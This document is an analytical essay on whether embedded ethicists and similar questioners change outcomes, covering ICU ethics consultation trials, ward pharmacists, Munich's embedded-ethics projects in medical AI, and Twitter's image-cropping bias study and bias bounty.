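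The claim about mortality deserves less confidence. AHRQ, the US federal health research agency that funded the trial, reported that the trial had allayed fears that ethics consultation was a subterfuge for "pulling the plug". But the results are compatible with anything from 5% fewer deaths to 24% more, so the trial may have been too small to detect an increase. When the Cochrane review pooled all four randomised trials, the consultation groups had 10% more deaths, with a plausible range from 1% fewer to 23% more.

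According to the same review, 92% of doctors and nurses and 87% of patients and relatives who answered a survey about their consultation rated it helpful, although more than a quarter of each group found it stressful. About 81% of staff agreed with the decision reached, compared with 72% of families. Only 108 patients and relatives answered, and there were no ratings from the usual-care group for comparison, so the survey is evidence that people welcomed the consultations but can't show whether the consultations improved anything.

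### An ethicist for every long-stay patient

The second large trial put the ethicist much closer to the team. In *Seeking to Reduce Nonbeneficial Treatment in the ICU*, Andereck, McGaughey and colleagues (2013) enrolled 384 patients who had spent at least five days in intensive care at a San Francisco hospital. They randomly assigned 174 of them to an ethicist, whether or not anyone had noticed a conflict. The ethicist visited the patient and family, asked about their values, looked for actual or potential problems, and followed the case until discharge. Schneiderman was a co-author, so hostility to the idea is unlikely to explain their findings.

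| | 2003: consultation | 2003: usual care | 2013: ethicist | 2013: usual care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 63% | 58% | 32% | 25% |
| *Among those who died:* | | | | |
| Days in hospital | 8.7 | 11.6 | 23 | 21 |
| Days in the ICU | 6.4 | 7.9 | 11 | 11 |
| Days on a ventilator | 6.5 | 8.2 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| Days of artificial nutrition | 7.4 | 8.4 | 16.5 | 15.9 |

None of the differences in the 2013 trial was statistically significant. The average cost of care for a patient who died was also nearly the same, at about $167,000 with the ethicist and $165,000 without.

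The Cochrane review suggests that the trials differed because the ethicists got involved at different times. In the 2003 trial, a nurse had already identified a conflict, so the consultant had something to resolve. In San Francisco, consultations happened on a schedule, and many families and doctors presumably agreed about treatment already. This explanation is plausible, and awkward for anyone who thinks a skeptic should be present from the start. An ethicist who arrives before a disagreement may prevent it, but may also spend most of their time on patients whose treatment nobody disputes.

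The San Francisco trial was also much too small to rule out the earlier effect. In it, 108 patients died, compared with 329 in the 2003 trial. If individual stays varied about as much in both trials, the uncertainty around the difference would have been about 1.7 times as large in San Francisco (√(329/108)). The 2003 reduction in ventilator days was significant at P = 0.03. An identical reduction would probably have gone undetected in San Francisco, so the two trials conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

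Still, the measured benefit has shrunk over time. In Schneiderman's 70-patient pilot in 2000, patients who died after a consultation had spent nine fewer days in intensive care than those who died without one. The reduction was 1.4 days in 2003 and zero in 2013. Small early trials often exaggerate benefits, so the true effect is probably nearer the lower end of this range.

### What later trials add

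Chen and colleagues reported the most dramatic result. They randomised 62 patients in Taiwan after a doctor or nurse asked for a consultation, and found that 85% of the consultation group reached a consensus about the goal of care, against 24% under usual care. But they defined consensus differently for the two groups. Under usual care, the family and the clinical team had to agree on an option. In the consultation group, somebody only had to follow one of the options the ethicist had called acceptable.

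The lengths of stay in this trial are suspicious too. The median stay was 25 days with a consultation and 70 without. Measured from when the conflict arose, the medians were 7 and 21 days. Medians don't subtract exactly, but most of the 45-day gap seems to come from the period before the conflict, which a consultation could not have shortened. The groups probably differed from the start, which can easily happen with groups of about 30.

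Cochrane's reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence from these four trials as very low and declined to say whether ethics consultation works. Together, the trials used 41 different measures of success, but none measured moral distress among staff, patients' involvement in decisions or their quality of life, which were among the reviewers' main outcomes.

More recent work has mostly tested broader interventions than ethics consultations alone. In *The effect of shared decision-making for critically ill patients*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) pooled 15 trials of interventions that included decision aids, structured family meetings and ethics consultations. Patients who died had slightly shorter ICU stays, but the researchers doubt that such a small difference matters in practice. They detected no effect on mortality or on relatives' anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress.

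A trial at Ghent University Hospital in Belgium tried instead to make doctors listen to doubts that their own staff already had. In *Coaching doctors to improve ethical decision-making in adult hospitalized patients* (Benoit, De Pauw and colleagues, 2024), psychologists coached doctors in ten departments, which started the coaching in random order. Doctors and nurses could also anonymously flag a patient whose treatment they thought excessive, and two flags alerted the treating doctor and the coach.

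The team had calculated that it needed 605 flagged patients, but it got only 125 out of 7,254. When the researchers asked why, 44% of nurses and 28% of doctors mentioned a fear of blaming doctors, and 43% of nurses didn't believe that a flag would change anything for the patient. These insiders were at the bedside every day and could flag a patient by pressing a button, but they mostly kept quiet. The surgical departments had not joined because they saw no need to improve, which is an unusually clear example of a common selection problem.

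Coaching may still have changed some decisions. Among all 6,614 patients analysed, doctors wrote new orders limiting resuscitation and intubation for 3.4% with coaching and 1.9% without. The researchers chose this comparison after the flagging had failed, so it is suggestive at best. Their original comparison of 83 flagged patients gave an odds ratio of 4.24, with a confidence interval from 4.21 to 4.27. That interval is too narrow to be credible, because the percentages for those patients imply only about 20 such orders. Staff ratings of the ethical climate did not change.

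A small Swedish trial found roughly the reverse. Brännström, Isaksson and Fischer Grönlund (2025), in *Effects of ethics communication in health care*, randomised nine wards and gave five of them monthly discussions of a difficult case. Staff on those five wards rated the ethical climate higher than other staff did, but their moral distress was no lower after six months. Only 58 people completed all the surveys, and the trial didn't measure patient outcomes.

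### Is shorter treatment a good result?

The trials of ethics consultation rely heavily on a measure that many ethicists reject. Andereck and colleagues defined "nonbeneficial treatment" as life-sustaining treatment for patients who had been in the ICU for five days and did not survive to discharge. On this definition, a week on a ventilator counts as nonbeneficial if the patient dies on the eighth day, even if the doctors had good reason for hope and the patient had asked them to try. The Cochrane review criticizes the measure on the same grounds and adds that some of this treatment probably benefited patients by respecting their wishes. Nanavaty recalls a dying woman's mother who said the family knew she was dying and asked what the hurry was to withdraw care.

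This objection is correct but limited. Fewer days on a ventilator could mean that an ethicist helped a family stop treatment the patient would have hated, or that the ethicist wore the family down. Shorter stays also tend to save money, so an ethicist employed by the hospital might shorten stays either by doing the job well or by putting the hospital's interests ahead of the patient's.

The measure is still useful for testing whether consultations influenced decisions. A difference between randomised groups is evidence that they did, whether or not shorter treatment is better, and the 2003 trial provides such evidence. But the measure can't show that the decisions were better. The objection also weakens the evidence from the negative trial. A good ethicist should sometimes argue for continuing treatment, and if consultations shortened care for some patients and lengthened it for others, the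 averages might not change.

Families in San Francisco didn't seem to notice that happening, and one might expect them to have noticed if it had. About 75% of patients and relatives in the ethicist's group gave their care one of the top two ratings, compared with 84% under usual care. Staff ratings went the other way, at 86% with the ethicist and 81% without. Both differences could be due to chance. The Cochrane reviewers nevertheless suggest that a service provided by the hospital might tend to satisfy its staff more than its patients. Nobody has tested this directly. None of these trials varied who employed the ethicist, whereas a randomised trial of auditors varied who paid them. None of the ethicist trials tracked whether the ethicists stayed in their posts.

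### The pharmacist on the round

In *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (1999), Lucian Leape of Harvard and his colleagues studied a simpler kind of questioner at Massachusetts General Hospital. A senior pharmacist joined the medical ICU's team on its rounds, stayed in the unit for the rest of the morning, and was on call for the rest of the day. *Outcomes-Pharmacist interventions reduce drug errors by 66%* (1999) reports that earlier research had found doctors made most prescribing errors because they lacked information about the drug or the patient when they wrote the order. A pharmacist on the round could supply that information as they wrote it.

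The researchers reviewed the records of randomly selected patients from before and after the change and counted the avoidable injuries from medication (preventable adverse drug events) that resulted from ordering errors. They did the same in a coronary care unit that had no pharmacist on its rounds.

| Preventable injuries from ordering errors, per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
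| Medical ICU, with the pharmacist | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Coronary care unit, for comparison | 10.9 | 12.4 |

The reduction in the medical ICU was

(10.4 − 3.5) / 10.4 ≈ 66%.

The comparison unit's rate rose by about 14%. If the medical ICU's rate would have followed the same trend without the pharmacist, it would have reached 11.8, and the pharmacist reduced it by about 70%. Doctors accepted 362 of the pharmacist's 366 recommendations about drug orders, or 99%.

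The study compared two units without randomly assigning which one got the pharmacist. The two periods were more than a year apart, and the hospital could have changed other things in the medical ICU in between. But the drop was large, the comparison unit had no similar drop, and the researchers measured injuries to patients instead of relying on the pharmacist's own assessment. That makes the study better evidence of a change in real-world outcomes than anything from the laboratory placements.

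Other hospitals have reported similar results. Kucukarslan, Peters and Mlynarek (2003), in *Pharmacists on rounding teams reduce preventable adverse drug events*, studied general medicine at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit. Preventable drug injuries were 78% lower with pharmacists on the rounds, according to Relias Media's *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care*. The study ward had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, so some of the benefit may have come from the additional staffing. *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* (Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, 2010) also found fewer prescribing errors and less related harm.

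*The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a review of antibiotic programmes, describes the most direct evidence on embedding itself, which comes from a teaching hospital in Taiwan. When pharmacists there joined the daily rounds and spoke to doctors in person, doctors accepted 89% of their recommendations, up from 65% when the pharmacists sent written advice. The two periods may have differed in other ways, and a pharmacist in the room can drop a weak suggestion before it counts as a recommendation. Even so, the increase gives some reason to think that being present makes advice more persuasive.

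### Checking errors and contesting aims

The most likely reason pharmacists have more success than ethicists is the kind of question they deal with. A doctor who learns that she has ordered ten times the right dose doesn't need to be persuaded that this is bad. She and the pharmacist want the same thing for the patient, they can usually settle any disagreement with a reference book, and changing the order takes a minute. Researchers can also measure the result without taking sides, since everyone agrees that a preventable drug injury is bad.

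An ethics consultant often has none of the pharmacist's advantages. When a family wants to continue treatment and a doctor thinks it futile, both may understand the medical facts and still disagree about what the treatment is for. No reference book can settle the question, and somebody may have to give up a sincerely held position. A 99% acceptance rate, which suggests competence in a pharmacist, would raise the question of whether an ethicist ever gave doctors unwelcome advice.

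The comparison is imperfect. The ethicists were tested in randomised trials, which tend to be harder to pass than the before-and-after study used for the pharmacist. The pharmacist was also in the unit every morning, while most of the ethicists came after a conflict had surfaced. Being there more often might help ethicists too, but it is probably not enough by itself, because the San Francisco ethicist visited every long-stay patient in the assigned group and had no measurable effect.

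The distinction also applies within each job. Pharmacists make contestable judgements about whether a drug's benefits justify its side effects. Ethicists do some plain checking, and Bell and colleagues give the example of clarifying the role of the person who decides on a patient's behalf. Hospitals could therefore test the checkable part of ethics consultation much as Leape tested the pharmacist. The Cochrane review suggests comparing patients' end-of-life care with their documented wishes, which would be a far better measure than days on a ventilator.

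Such a test would cover only a minority of cases, because most patients have not stated their wishes about end-of-life care. Of the 1,150 patients in Kaohsiung, 50 had an advance directive, and 254 had expressed such wishes. For most of the others, the consultants had to ask relatives what the patient would have wanted.

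## Ethicists embedded in medical AI projects

Teams that build medical AI face both the kind of problem that pharmacists on ward rounds solve well and the kind that ethics consultants struggle with. An example of the first kind is a model that reads chest X-rays less accurately for older women, a fault that someone can measure and perhaps fix. The second kind includes disputes about aims, such as whether robots should look after old people at all. Since 2019, researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have placed ethicists and social scientists in seven health AI projects to work on both kinds of problem, a method they call "embedded ethics". It resembles STIR, except that the ethicist is expected to make recommendations as well as ask questions. The group has documented a few design changes, along with many findings and discussions that may or may not have changed anything.

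### The proposal

McLennan and colleagues modelled the role partly on ethics consultation in hospitals. They want the ethicist to anticipate, identify and help resolve ethical issues in every phase of a project, from planning and programming to testing and use. They define an ethical issue as any uncertainty or disagreement about what to do or how to understand an ethical concept, whether it arises in the team, the literature or wider society. This definition is broad enough to include questions about what a device is for and who will benefit from it. They insist that ethicists shouldn't assume that technology is the best answer to a social need, or try to make a product more marketable.

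One example of a fully integrated ethicist is Jeantine Lunshof of Harvard's Wyss Institute, who attends laboratory meetings, helps draft research protocols and co-writes papers. A project that can't afford its own ethicist can have an outside ethicist join its meetings regularly. Either way, the team should agree at the start how often to meet and who will attend.

The ethicist should state which ethical theory a recommendation is based on and why it suits the project, so that developers can challenge the reasoning. The job requires training in ethical analysis and a basic knowledge of both machine learning and the relevant field of medicine. However, *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), which draws on 70 ethics workshops outside medicine, warns that facilitators who gain credibility through technical fluency may lose the distance they need to raise anything new.

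The proposal is vaguest about what happens when the ethicist and the developers disagree. McLennan and colleagues want the team to decide in advance whether the lead developer has the final say, as the doctor usually does in a hospital, or whether the team shares authority more evenly. They also call for a process for handling disputes but don't describe one.

McLennan and colleagues recommend a report that would ideally list disagreements and unresolved issues, as far as confidentiality allows. This report would probably be the ethicist's main source of leverage. Developers might rather fix a problem than explain in public why they hadn't, but only if they can't veto the report. McLennan and colleagues accept that regulation, certification or other enforcement will sometimes be necessary to stop embedded ethics from becoming "ethics washing", in which a company uses ethicists to look responsible.

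### The toolbox

*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes nine methods the group used in its seven projects. The embedded researchers also attend ordinary team meetings and, where possible, work in the same place as the developers, so they can ask about technical details and notice problems as they come up. The last column of the table gives the furthest level of effect that the published examples support.

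| Method | What the embedded researchers do | Example | Furthest level documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Summarise known ethical problems for the team | Reviews of AI in dermatology and of biomarkers for skin disease | Awareness |
| Stakeholder analysis | Work out who builds, uses or is affected by the technology, and where their interests clash | Overviews made early in projects | Awareness |
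| Observation | Shadow the team and record how it makes decisions | Unanswered questions about brain implants after a trial | Awareness |
| Peer-to-peer interviews | Ask colleagues about their careers, daily work and its purpose | Roboticists' assumptions about health care, later discussed in workshops | Deliberation |
| Focus groups | Ask outsiders to discuss concrete scenarios | Nursing students' suggestions for using a care robot | Awareness |
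| Interviews with outsiders | Question patient representatives, industry staff and others | Problems in research on skin-disease biomarkers | Awareness |
| Bias analysis | Look for missing groups and missing variables in the data | Extra variables in software that advises on treatment | Changed decision |
| Workshops | Discuss findings with the team and look for remedies | Published documentation for a skin-lesion model | Changed decision |
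| Joint publication | Write papers with engineers and doctors | Design requirements for a robot's data recorder | Changed decision |

Willem and colleagues note that when embedded ethicists interview their colleagues, people may open up to someone they work with, but may also leave things out because they assume the interviewer already knows them or because they don't want a colleague to hear them. Embedding an ethicist also takes a lot of time. They recommend at least one full-time position for the length of the project, and suggest that projects with less funding embed someone only in selected phases.

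### What the developers changed

The best-documented change concerns GARMI, a humanoid robot that TUM engineers are developing to assist older people. In *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) describe working alongside the engineers for more than four years. The engineers were already building a first prototype when the collaboration began. The embedded team consisted of ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and two roboticists from the host project.

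The social scientists first objected to how the engineers consulted health workers. The engineers showed the workers videos, told them the robot was nothing to fear and had them operate a robot arm. The social scientists thought this was designed to win acceptance and left little room to learn from the people who would use the robot. They brought three roboticists and three nursing experts together to build Lego models of care robots, and the combined team later ran focus groups with health workers and the public.

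The data recorder came out of this later work. The embedded team had been discussing responsibility as a philosophical concept when its lawyers raised the more urgent question of how anyone would establish what had happened if the robot hurt someone. The engineers proposed a recorder. After the focus groups led by the social scientists, the team decided that nurses, older users and other non-experts should also be able to understand the recording, so it added a tool that displays the events visually. It also kept stored data to a minimum.

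This is a changed decision, and the account of who contributed what is unusually clear. Engineers might well have thought of a recorder on their own, since it also helps them find faults, but a display that a nurse can follow seems much more likely to have come from the social scientists. Breuer and colleagues don't report anyone using the recorder to investigate an accident, so its effect in practice is unknown.

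A separate grant from a Bavarian research institute paid for the embedded team, so it was financially independent of its host. *AI-Assisted Ethics?* (2023), an interview study on assistive technology, suggests that ethicists should not belong to the same institute as the developers, and the team met that condition too. But the host was very receptive. Sami Haddadin, a roboticist at the institute that runs the GARMI project, co-wrote both the 2022 proposal for embedded ethics and this account of how it went. Breuer and colleagues also found the strongest effects on the roboticists who belonged to the embedded team and were paid from its grant.

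The team kept working together after the grant ended. The main threat to retention was the demands of academic careers, not conflict with the engineers. As doctoral students advanced, they found it harder to make time for the shared work because it took considerable effort and counted little toward a degree in their own subject.

Another changed decision comes from METHAD, a project to build software that advises on moral dilemmas in hospitals. Its team was two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor. If developers leave a factor out of such a program, doctors can't enter it, so the team looked for missing variables and added the relevant ones to the data and the user interface. For example, the program's assessment of a treatment should include the patient's estimated quality of life afterwards as well as the extra years of life. Willem and colleagues don't say which member of the team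 raised the problem. A team building software for ethical advice would almost certainly need an ethicist anyway, so the case is a poor guide to what an ethicist would add to an ordinary project.

In DR-AI, a project on diagnostic tools for dermatology and radiology, the embedded researchers' work changed the documentation. Developers often fail to communicate what a medical model is for and where it stops working, so the researchers organised workshops around "model cards", standard sheets that state a model's intended uses, performance and limits. The team then published a card with its paper on a skin-lesion classifier, and the discussions informed the paper's section on limitations. The documentation could prevent misuse if later developers read it, but Willem and colleagues don't report any change to the classifier.

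Two other projects produced important findings with no documented response. In MedAIcine, researchers tested models that flag abnormal chest X-rays. The gap in the models' performance between men and women was larger among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. Willem and colleagues call for better methods but describe no corrected model. In NEUROTECH, an embedded researcher studying brain-implant trials found that the end of the trials hadn't been fully thought through, including who would maintain or remove the devices. The group concluded that such trials need exit plans and identified who should help write them, but it doesn't report that anyone wrote one.

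### Questions too large for the project

Some ethicists who practise embedded ethics have candid doubts about it. 4D PICTURE is a European project to help people with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma choose between treatments. It combines models that predict treatment outcomes, a conversation tool based on patients' stories, and a map of the steps in their care. In *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*, Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025) explain how the project's ethicists identified 13 ethical challenges by studying the plans for each part, searching the literature on the problems they expected, and discussing the results with the other researchers.

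Some ethical concerns are concrete enough for a team to act on. Bak and colleagues describe a model that predicts quality of life after a stroke. Adding the patient's postcode might make it more accurate, because people in poorer districts tend to do worse. This could help a health service decide where to improve care. But if a hospital used the prediction to decide whose treatment was worth the cost, it would penalise people for living in a poor district.

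Bak and colleagues mostly document effects on awareness and deliberation. The ethicists held a session on environmental sustainability, which was not in the original plan, and asked every part of the project to explain at the next general meeting how it would address the subject. They also began working with the designers on problems that might come up while shadowing patients. Bak and colleagues don't report that the ethicists changed a prediction model.

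The twelfth challenge is the ethicists' position. Bak and colleagues worry that analysis so close to daily research may leave no room for more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health care. Research ethics committees are unlikely to address these questions, because they have focused on matters such as privacy in individual projects and lack a framework for judging the wider collaboration with industry. Ethicists can then "secure power instead of challenging it" by treating a problem of power as a fault in a person or a technical system.

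This worry is well founded. Even without cowardice or financial motives, an ethicist who wants to be useful will naturally spend more time on questions the team can settle by next month, such as whether to use postcodes, than on how much control technology companies should have over hospitals, which nobody at a project meeting can decide. Bleher and Braun (2023), in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, trace the same tendency to the method's design, since the problems that come up during engineering determine which practice the ethicist deals with.

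Members of the public in the GARMI focus groups also kept leaving the prepared scenarios to talk about superintelligence and about robots replacing human nurses entirely. Breuer and colleagues considered these subjects outside the scope of a study on assistance robots, although the social scientists found the digressions interesting as a lesson about method. Limiting the scope this way was reasonable for getting design requirements, but the most important question for a nurse may be whether robots will replace nurses.

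It is defensible for an embedded ethicist to keep to a narrow task, because one who raised corporate power at every meeting would soon have little influence on anything else. But the project team or its funder would be wrong to treat the ethicist's presence as evidence that somebody had dealt with larger questions like that one.

Patients can be overlooked too. In *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne (2026) imagine Helena, an 81-year-old who refuses the cameras and sensors her children want to install. She has not told them she is in a relationship with a neighbour. An ethicist who talks only to developers could easily miss a reason like this. Moerenhout and colleagues point out that the Munich toolbox suggests ways of involving such people but doesn't require it. In their alternative, ethicists and designers identify the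 tensions, then must explore solutions with the people affected before changing the design.

### What developers ask for

Developers seem to want help with ethics, but they don't all want a colleague who questions the project. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups with 13 people from five American academic institutions. The participants asked for clearer guidelines, checklists, more varied data from other institutions and ethics review boards that understand AI. Some also wanted a bioethicist on the team. One thought research was harder without a bioethicist "at your beck and call", which suggests a helper more than an independent critic.

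The Munich researchers faced similar expectations. Willem and colleagues report that technical staff often hoped the embedded researcher would judge whether their research was ethical, which the staff took to be an ethics board's job. Burema (2025) describes the resulting confusion in *The challenges of being an in-house AI ethicist*, drawing on her own experience at an academic institution, where her job combined several roles, including auditor and educator. These two roles conflict because people are less likely to admit ignorance to a teacher who may also have to report them.

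One of Fantus's participants had studied ethics at medical school but ignored it in machine-learning research until journal reviewers raised it. This counts in favour of external review, which came late but could block publication. The same participant said that without more training, "I don't even know what the problems are." Someone who can't recognise the problems won't know when to call an ethicist, which supports McLennan and colleagues' case for regular contact.

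The participants also raised corporate power, the subject that Bak and colleagues feared would be lost. One worried that large technology companies would push their models into hospitals for profit without the same checks. Academic developers compete with those companies, so they aren't neutral, but an ethicist who brought up the subject might find them more interested than expected. The study is a small pilot, and 7 of the 13 participants were graduate students or research assistants. The moderator also told participants about her background in bioethics, which may have made them more likely to say they wanted a bioethicist.

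### A critic outside the project

One proposed safeguard against capture is to pair the embedded researcher with an outside colleague who criticises the analysis. *Action research at the BBC* describes researchers who worked inside the broadcaster while studying its use of AI. They felt obliged to keep examining their own motives and possible conflicts of interest, and relied on academic friends to help, but this help was unpaid and the conversations were too irregular. They recommend formally appointing "critical friends" from outside the project and scheduling meetings with them throughout.

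Bak and colleagues suggest a more limited version, in which an external ethicist checks the list of ethical challenges. They had checked their own list with 4D PICTURE's researchers, which is a good way to catch misunderstandings about the project but is unlikely to reveal what its members would rather not discuss.

An outsider is useful because people can't easily see how much a team has changed them. *Researching and practicing ARTIVISM through field-crossing*, a paper on anthropological fieldwork, warns that self-reflection has limits. After a year in a group, strong ties can create conflicts of interest over how to interpret the findings. An outside colleague who read the GARMI transcripts might have asked why the study set aside the fear that robots would replace nurses. The embedded team would then have had to explain that choice, though it might have had a good reason for it.

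Pairing an embedded ethicist with an outside critic does much less to address the ethicist's dependence on the host. *The role of embedded research in quality improvement*, a review of researchers working inside health-care organisations, reports that some hesitated to design studies that might make the host look bad, and that internal rules can prevent researchers from publishing findings the host considers harmful. An outside critic may notice the hesitation but can't change the rules, and may not be allowed to see the relevant notes.

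The critic also has to be an outsider. Alena Buyx of TUM co-authored the 2022 proposal, the toolbox, the GARMI account and the 4D PICTURE review, so a friendly colleague from the same circle would probably share many of its assumptions. Neither the BBC researchers nor Bak and colleagues tested whether a critic changes the analysis. Teams could easily find out by saving a copy of each analysis before the critic sees it, and using a critic takes little enough effort to try in the meantime.

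### No comparison group

No evaluation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to compare finished medical AI systems built with an embedded ethicist to similar systems built without one. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge a "certain silence" in the wider literature about the effects of such collaborations, and the newest work has not filled that gap. *Machine learning for precision medicine* reports that developers became more aware of the people their decisions affect after imagining themselves as patients, but the exercise used hypothetical designs. *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation* comes from a project that embedded ethicists in the early development of a wearable device to shape it, but the study consists of interviews and does not measure the ethicists' effect on the device. *Beyond the algorithm* recommends embedded ethics for AI in radiology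 and oncology without testing it.

A randomized trial could fairly test whether an embedded ethicist narrows the gap in accuracy between the patients a system serves best and worst, which is easier to check than the rest of the ethicist's job. A funder could take projects that had all asked for an ethicist, pay for one in a randomly chosen half, and later measure the gap in both halves. Because every team would have asked for an ethicist, differences in the teams' willingness to have one could not explain the result.

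The difficulty is the number of projects. Suppose an ethicist reduces the gap by half a standard deviation, which is half the typical spread between projects. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63 projects,

or 126 in total. If the effect were twice as large, 32 would be enough. The Munich group's toolbox draws on seven.

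## Ethics teams at Twitter, Google and Microsoft

The Munich ethicists worked mostly in research projects, and one of their teams brought its own grant. At Twitter, Google and Microsoft the skeptics were employees, so the companies whose products they questioned could fire them. Twitter's team helped end the use of a photo-cropping method that worked unevenly, then lost almost all its members when Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Google parted with both leaders of its Ethical AI team within three months of a dispute over a research paper. Microsoft cut one ethics team from about 30 people to none but kept other staff working on responsible AI. These departures are far better known than anything the teams changed, so they are a poor guide to how much such teams usually achieve.

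### The cropping study at Twitter

In 2018 Twitter began cropping photos automatically so that users could see more posts at a glance. It used a saliency model, trained on recordings of eye movements, to predict where people would look first in a photo. The model scored points across the photo, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring one.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white doctoral student, complained that Twitter's image-cropping software favoured his face over a Black colleague's. Other users ran their own tests, and the complaint spread over a weekend. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes a photograph of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, in which the preview showed McConnell's face.

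Twitter had looked for bias before it launched the tool. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) explains that staff put two faces from different groups into one image, recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no bias, but the test was small. With 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result by

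1.96 × √(0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.069,

or about 7 percentage points in either direction. If the software really chose the white face 54% of the time, a test of this size would have detected it only about one time in five.

The company's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's owner) then ran a much larger test with a researcher from another team. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used photographs of celebrities: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each comparison, they drew 10,000 random pairs and recorded which person the software chose. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the results as differences from an even split, which correspond to the following shares.

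| Comparison | Favoured group chosen | Other group chosen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 58% | 42% | 0.72 |
| White people over Black people | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| White women over Black women | 57% | 43% | 0.75 |
| White men over Black men | 52% | 48% | 0.92 |

The last column is the smaller share divided by the larger. Yee and colleagues count a ratio as "disparate impact" if it is no higher than 1 − ε, where ε is the amount of inequality one will tolerate. American regulators use a ratio of four-fifths as a rule of thumb in hiring, which would make ε 0.2. By that standard, the software treated men worse than women and Black women worse than white women, and the other two gaps were within the tolerance.

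The 2-point gap between white and Black men may not be real at all. Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of 1 point, but this only covers the random drawing of pairs from their own photographs, and with 10,000 pairs they used the same pictures many times. Suppose each photograph had a fixed score and the higher score always won. If there were no real difference between the groups, the standard error from choosing m photographs of one group and n of the other would be about

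√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

The sampling error is 1.4 points for the 606 white men and 1,348 Black men, so a different set of celebrities could easily have produced no gap. For the women it is 2.3 points. Their 7-point gap is about three times as large, so it probably wasn't due to chance in which photographs the team collected.

The racial gaps also depended on how the team ran the test. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining two together, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. The preference for women over men remained. They suspected that contrast played a role, since lighter skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in many of the photographs, but they called this explanation speculative.

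Whatever the cause, the software amplified small differences in score by always cropping around whatever scored highest. If two people in a photograph scored almost equally, every user who posted it would still get a crop around the same person. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias" and suggest reducing it by choosing at random among the high-scoring regions or by letting users pick.

They found less support for another complaint, that the software cropped to women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs of each sex, at most three crops per sample missed the head, and those landed on things like the numbers on sports shirts. With samples this small, though, the true rate of such misses could be as high as about 8%.

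The team recommended removing saliency-based cropping rather than retraining the model until the shares were equal, because even with a perfectly balanced model, people would not get to choose how they appeared. Twitter's managers agreed that people should make that choice. The recommendation addressed whether to use AI at all, a question embedded ethicists seldom get to settle.

### How much credit the team deserves

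Gizmodo (2022) reports that Twitter stopped using the cropping software after META's researchers found evidence of racial bias, but the dates suggest the researchers played a smaller role. On October 1, 2020, less than two weeks after Madland's complaint and before the new study was finished, Twitter promised to rely less on automatic cropping and to show people a preview of their pictures. By the time Twitter published the study in May 2021, it had already tested uncropped photographs on phones and released them to everyone.

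Users' complaints therefore probably did most to start the change, and managers chose its direction before the ethics team had its results. The team may still have affected how far the change went. A company facing only a viral complaint might have adjusted the model, declared it fair and kept it. The team's published numbers and its argument against repairing the model made that harder. It's difficult to say more without knowing what Twitter's product managers planned in October.

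The change reached users, whereas most of the laboratory and medical AI projects had no evidence that theirs did. The phone app now showed ordinary photographs whole, so nobody in them was cropped out. Twitter had still not fully withdrawn cropping in September 2021, when a spokesperson told Tech Brew (*Behind the scenes*, 2021) that the company was working on uncropped photographs for the website.

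By then META had invited outsiders to compete at finding problems in the same software. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, modelled the competition on "bug bounties", in which companies pay hackers to report security flaws. From July 30 to August 6, 2021, anyone could examine the cropping code and submit evidence of harm. According to Tech Brew, the team had eight entries on the last evening and about 32 the next morning, with less than 48 hours to grade them.

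The winner, Bogdan Kulynych of the Swiss university EPFL, showed that the model favored young, slim and light-skinned faces. Other entrants found that it rarely selected people with white hair and favored English text over Arabic in memes. These findings added to the team's own study, which had covered only race and sex. In *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Twitter promised to use the competition's scoring system in its internal risk assessments, which could have influenced later products.

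The scoring system gave more points for harms that affected more people. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, told Tech Brew that this discouraged work on harms to small groups such as transgender people.

Executives' support mattered a great deal here. Chowdhury had approval from Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, and her colleague Jutta Williams found that mentioning his name helped resolve delays in other departments. Yet AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* points out that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which outsiders could already test by posting pictures from dummy accounts. Prizes totalled $7,000. Opening the software that ranked posts or matched users to advertisements would have been a much harder decision.

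### Research on the timeline and on abuse

Twitter let researchers study its ranking software but didn't withdraw it. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a long-running experiment in which Twitter had randomly assigned nearly two million daily users to a reverse-chronological timeline. The paper compared them with users of the personalised timeline to measure how much further the algorithm spread each party's posts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

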